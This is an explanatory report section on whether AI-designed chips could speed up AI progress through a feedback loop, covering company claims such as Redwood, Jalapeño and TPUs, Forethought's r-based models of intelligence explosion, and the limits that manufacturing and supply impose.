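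Researchers had probably neglected a useful kind of layer, partly because it fit GPUs poorly. But Mishra and colleagues found it using ordinary H100s, by reshaping the calculation to suit matrix units, and it has so far worked best as a small addition to existing model architectures. They trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 70B, so the gain could shrink or grow at the scale of commercial models.

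## Whether AI-designed chips speed up AI progress

If AI can design better chips in less time, developers will have more computing power to build better AI, which can then design the next chips. If each round also made the next one faster, AI progress could speed up a great deal. Several companies say they are building such a cycle, but they don't all mean the same thing.

### Who claims the cycle

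Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to build the cycle directly. At Google they had developed AI to improve TPU design, and Mirhoseini also led the device-placement experiments described earlier. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own*, the start-up had raised $335 million by January 2026 with fewer than 10 employees. It plans to start by helping other companies design chips faster. Goldie imagines the company later building its own chips, training its own models and letting the two evolve together. Div Garg, who runs another AI start-up, told the paper that such systems work well for very specific tasks but are still a very long way from replacing people.

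In its June announcement of the Jalapeño chip, OpenAI describes a cycle in which better infrastructure leads to better models and products, and revenue from the products pays for the next infrastructure. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), makes a similar argument in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* and adds that later generations of the chip are under way. This cycle would work even if people designed every chip. OpenAI makes a more modest claim about AI design, which is that if AI helps engineers design better chips faster, computing could become cheaper across the industry.

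The boldest claim comes from Architect Labs, a start-up that says its AI system designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks. Two architects wrote the specification, and the system generated the RTL, the tests, the firmware and the kernels. Redwood is meant for robots and drones. An FPGA version already runs language models with several billion weights. The company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), reports that the system can check and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, and that a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next version.

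The two weeks cover the work up to a tested FPGA design, but a manufactured chip would also need layout, tape-out and production. The performance figures are therefore projections. Architect Labs used FPGA measurements to estimate how an 8-nanometre version would perform, then compared the estimate with a real Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots. By this estimate, Redwood would be 3.4 times as efficient. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that Nvidia will release a successor in the first half of 2027, which Nvidia says will use 40% less power than the current Super version at the same performance. If Architect Labs used the Super version as its baseline, Redwood would be only about twice as efficient as the successor. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, still finds the project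 a useful look at how co-design could change, but calls it a prototype and a projection.

### When a feedback loop accelerates

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. Their organisation, Forethought, studies the effects of advanced AI.

| Feedback through | Work that AI would automate | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
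| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | research at AI companies | about three months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | research at chip designers, chip manufacturers and toolmakers | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories | years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ on Earth |

The last two columns are very rough, as the group says. Each percentage is for a case where AI has taken over all the work in that row and isn't slowed by regulation or other human obstacles. For chip technology, the group thinks the current kind of chip allows only about a 100-fold gain, and the rest would need something new.

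Most methods in this report would automate only part of the chip-technology row, which also includes research at TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. New designs have a shorter delay than most other work in that row, because existing factories can often start making them within weeks.

A feedback loop accelerates only if each improvement speeds up further research by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. In a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the Forethought group expresses this condition with r, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

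Suppose AI systems do all the research on chips, and doubling chip performance lets a company run twice as many of these AI systems. Past research totals 100,000 researcher-years, and the AI workforce adds 10,000 a year, so doubling the total takes 10 years. For simplicity, the workforce grows only at the end of the 10 years.

| r | Rise in chip performance | New research per year | Time to double the total again |
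| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 14,000 | 14 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 20,000 | 10 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 40,000 | 5 years |

For chip technology, the group starts with an r of about 5, estimated from historical data. It lowers this to 3 by assuming that human thinking made up 60% of the research inputs, then doubles it to 6 because more computing power also makes it possible to train more capable models. It then lowers the figure to 4 because the easiest ideas are gone, and allows for a further reduction as chips approach physical limits. It still expects r to be comfortably above 1.

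Most of these adjustments are guesses, but the figure of 4 would have to be four times too high for r to fall to 1. A bigger problem is that the historical data measure performance per dollar, which also reflects advances in manufacturing, so they don't show what r would be if AI improved only architectures and circuits.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a newer estimate for software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

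The loops can also reinforce one another, and the Forethought group adds their r values together. If software had an r of 0.8 and chip technology 0.4, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into an economic model. In the model, research in one field makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research, much as in OpenAI's account. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Automating a little chip research could therefore matter more if software research is automated too.

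Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many models of this type make singularities look too easy because they treat feedback as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, and Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. This ranges from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing today's chip-printing technology. If a round can't get shorter than some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite.

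Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work needed to double computing speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In reality, factories need time to make each new generation of chips, however fast the AI runs.

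### What shorter design times could add

Suppose each generation of chips doubles performance, and takes 18 months to design and 12 to make and deploy. Suppose also that generations don't overlap, so engineers start the next design only when the last chips are in use. Then:

growth per year = 2^(12 / months per generation)

| Design time | Months per generation | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
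| 18 months | 30 | 1.32 times |
| 9 months | 21 | 1.49 times |
| 2 weeks | 12.5 | 1.95 times |
| none | 12 | 2 times |

Halving the design time would make performance after five years about 7 times as high as at the start, instead of 4 times. But one cut in design time raises the growth rate only once. If AI halved the design time again with every generation, the generations would take 30, 21, 16.5 and 14.25 months, approaching 12. The growth rate would level off at one doubling per year. Going beyond that would require faster manufacturing or larger gains per generation.

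The result depends heavily on the assumptions, including whether chip generations overlap, as they usually do at chip companies. If engineers start each design as soon as the previous one tapes out, new chips arrive every 18 months, or every 9 months with faster design. Faster design then raises growth from 1.59 to 2.52 times a year, so design time matters even more than it does without overlap. However, the AI that helps with each design has to run on older chips, because the newest ones are still being manufactured. The feedback from chips to chip design therefore still includes the manufacturing delay.

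Performance might also less than double each generation if generations come sooner, because new memory and manufacturing processes arrive on their suppliers' schedules. Suppose these alone improve performance by a factor of 1.41 every 30 months, and better design contributes another factor of 1.41 per generation. Without overlap, halving the design time would then raise annual performance growth from a factor of 1.32 to 1.40, rather than to the 1.49 expected if performance still doubled each generation.

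Twelve months may also be too short for production and deployment. Jalapeño, for example, will probably take about two years to go from tape-out to large-scale production. If production and deployment take 24 months after tape-out and don't overlap with the next chip's design, cutting design time from 18 months to 9 raises annual growth only from 1.22x to 1.29x.

### How far the cycle is closed today

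In the full cycle, AI improves a chip's design, a factory makes the chip, and the chip trains or runs the AI that works on its successor. Some chips have already gone through most of these steps.

| Chip | What AI contributed | Manufactured? | What it does | Does AI that depends on it help design later chips? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | small arithmetic circuits | yes | trains and serves models | very likely |
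| Google TPUs | arithmetic circuits | yes, according to Google | train and serve models | yes |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | arithmetic circuits, faster checking, kernels | yes | serves models | not reported |
| Architect Labs Redwood | everything below the specification | no, runs on an FPGA | serves small models | yes, according to the company |

Google has probably come closest to completing, at scale, the cycle in which AI helps design the chips that AI runs on. Jeff Dean described AlphaEvolve's circuit as a case of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies", in a statement quoted in *Ben Livengood's Shortform*. Google also depends on TPUs much more than its rivals do. Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026) reports that most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure uses them.

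A closed cycle can still be very weak. Suppose AI makes each new chip 1% better than it would otherwise have been, and a 1% better chip makes AI 1% more useful for chip design. AI's contribution to the next chip then rises from 1% to 1.01%. Google's savings are not public. The AI-designed circuits in the H100 probably saved so little area that they contributed almost nothing to the models trained on it.

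OpenAI's circuit savings are larger, but Jalapeño only runs inference. It could still help train new models. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding relies on models that generate many attempts at a problem and learn from whether they succeed. Generating the attempts is inference, which a chip like Jalapeño could do. Moving users' requests to Jalapeño can also free GPUs for training.

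AI agents that design chips also need inference. By June, OpenAI's engineers were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model, on samples of Jalapeño in the lab. A model running on Jalapeño could help design the next chip, but OpenAI has not said that this has happened. The company planned to first deploy Jalapeño at the end of 2026, so the AI that has worked on later generations must have run mostly on other chips.

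Redwood is the only chip in the table whose developer says that a model running on that design helped with its successor. *Redwood* calls this an early step towards recursive self-improvement. But the model would presumably have been just as helpful on a GPU, and Alibaba had already trained it on other hardware. The example shows that the cycle is possible, but not that the new hardware made the next design faster or better.

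People also still make the main architectural decisions, both at Architect Labs and at the larger companies. AI that improves only the parts of a design can't do much to speed up changes like the new number formats and instructions that produced Nvidia's largest past gains.

### Limits on supply and faster gains from software

A better design adds computing power only after factories turn it into chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. A chip designed nine months sooner still needs factory capacity, high-bandwidth memory and a data centre with enough electricity to run it.

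Even after production begins, the new chips are at first a small part of the total. The Forethought group estimates from the growth of Nvidia's revenue that making as many AI chips as already exist takes about 12 months. If a new design is 20% faster and makes up half of all chips after a year, the average chip is only 10% faster than it would have been with the old design.

Better designs still help during shortages. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, chips with 1.5 times the throughput per watt can do 1.5 times the work. A design that needs less silicon or memory for the same work also helps when factories can't meet demand. Shortages are a stronger reason to doubt that frequent new designs would help much, because each one competes for the same factory space and memory.

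Faster kernels avoid most of these delays because a company can install them on chips it already owns. Suppose AI-written kernels make a company's models run 1.3 times as fast today, while a chip with the same advantage would take two years to arrive. By then, the kernels would have provided extra computing equal to about seven months of the original fleet's work. This gain comes from the software loop and doesn't depend on AI designing chips. But kernels can't exceed the hardware limits described by the roofline model, and engineers eventually need new hardware to raise those limits. New chips also give AI new kernels to optimise, as Jalapeño did for Codex.

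Cheaper inference also helps immediately, but only some of the benefit may go to research. Friar expects greater efficiency to increase demand by making more uses worthwhile, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. If customers use all the extra capacity, it speeds up AI research only through the revenue it brings in.

How much AI-designed chips matter depends partly on how much computing power software research needs. Chan and colleagues find the evidence on this mixed. If small experiments can show what will work in the largest models, software progress could accelerate on existing chips, and better hardware might arrive too late to affect the early stages. If experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't sustain an acceleration. Progress would then depend much more on new chips and how quickly factories could make them. 80,000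 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops beyond software may take 5 to 20 years to have dramatic effects, rather than a few months.
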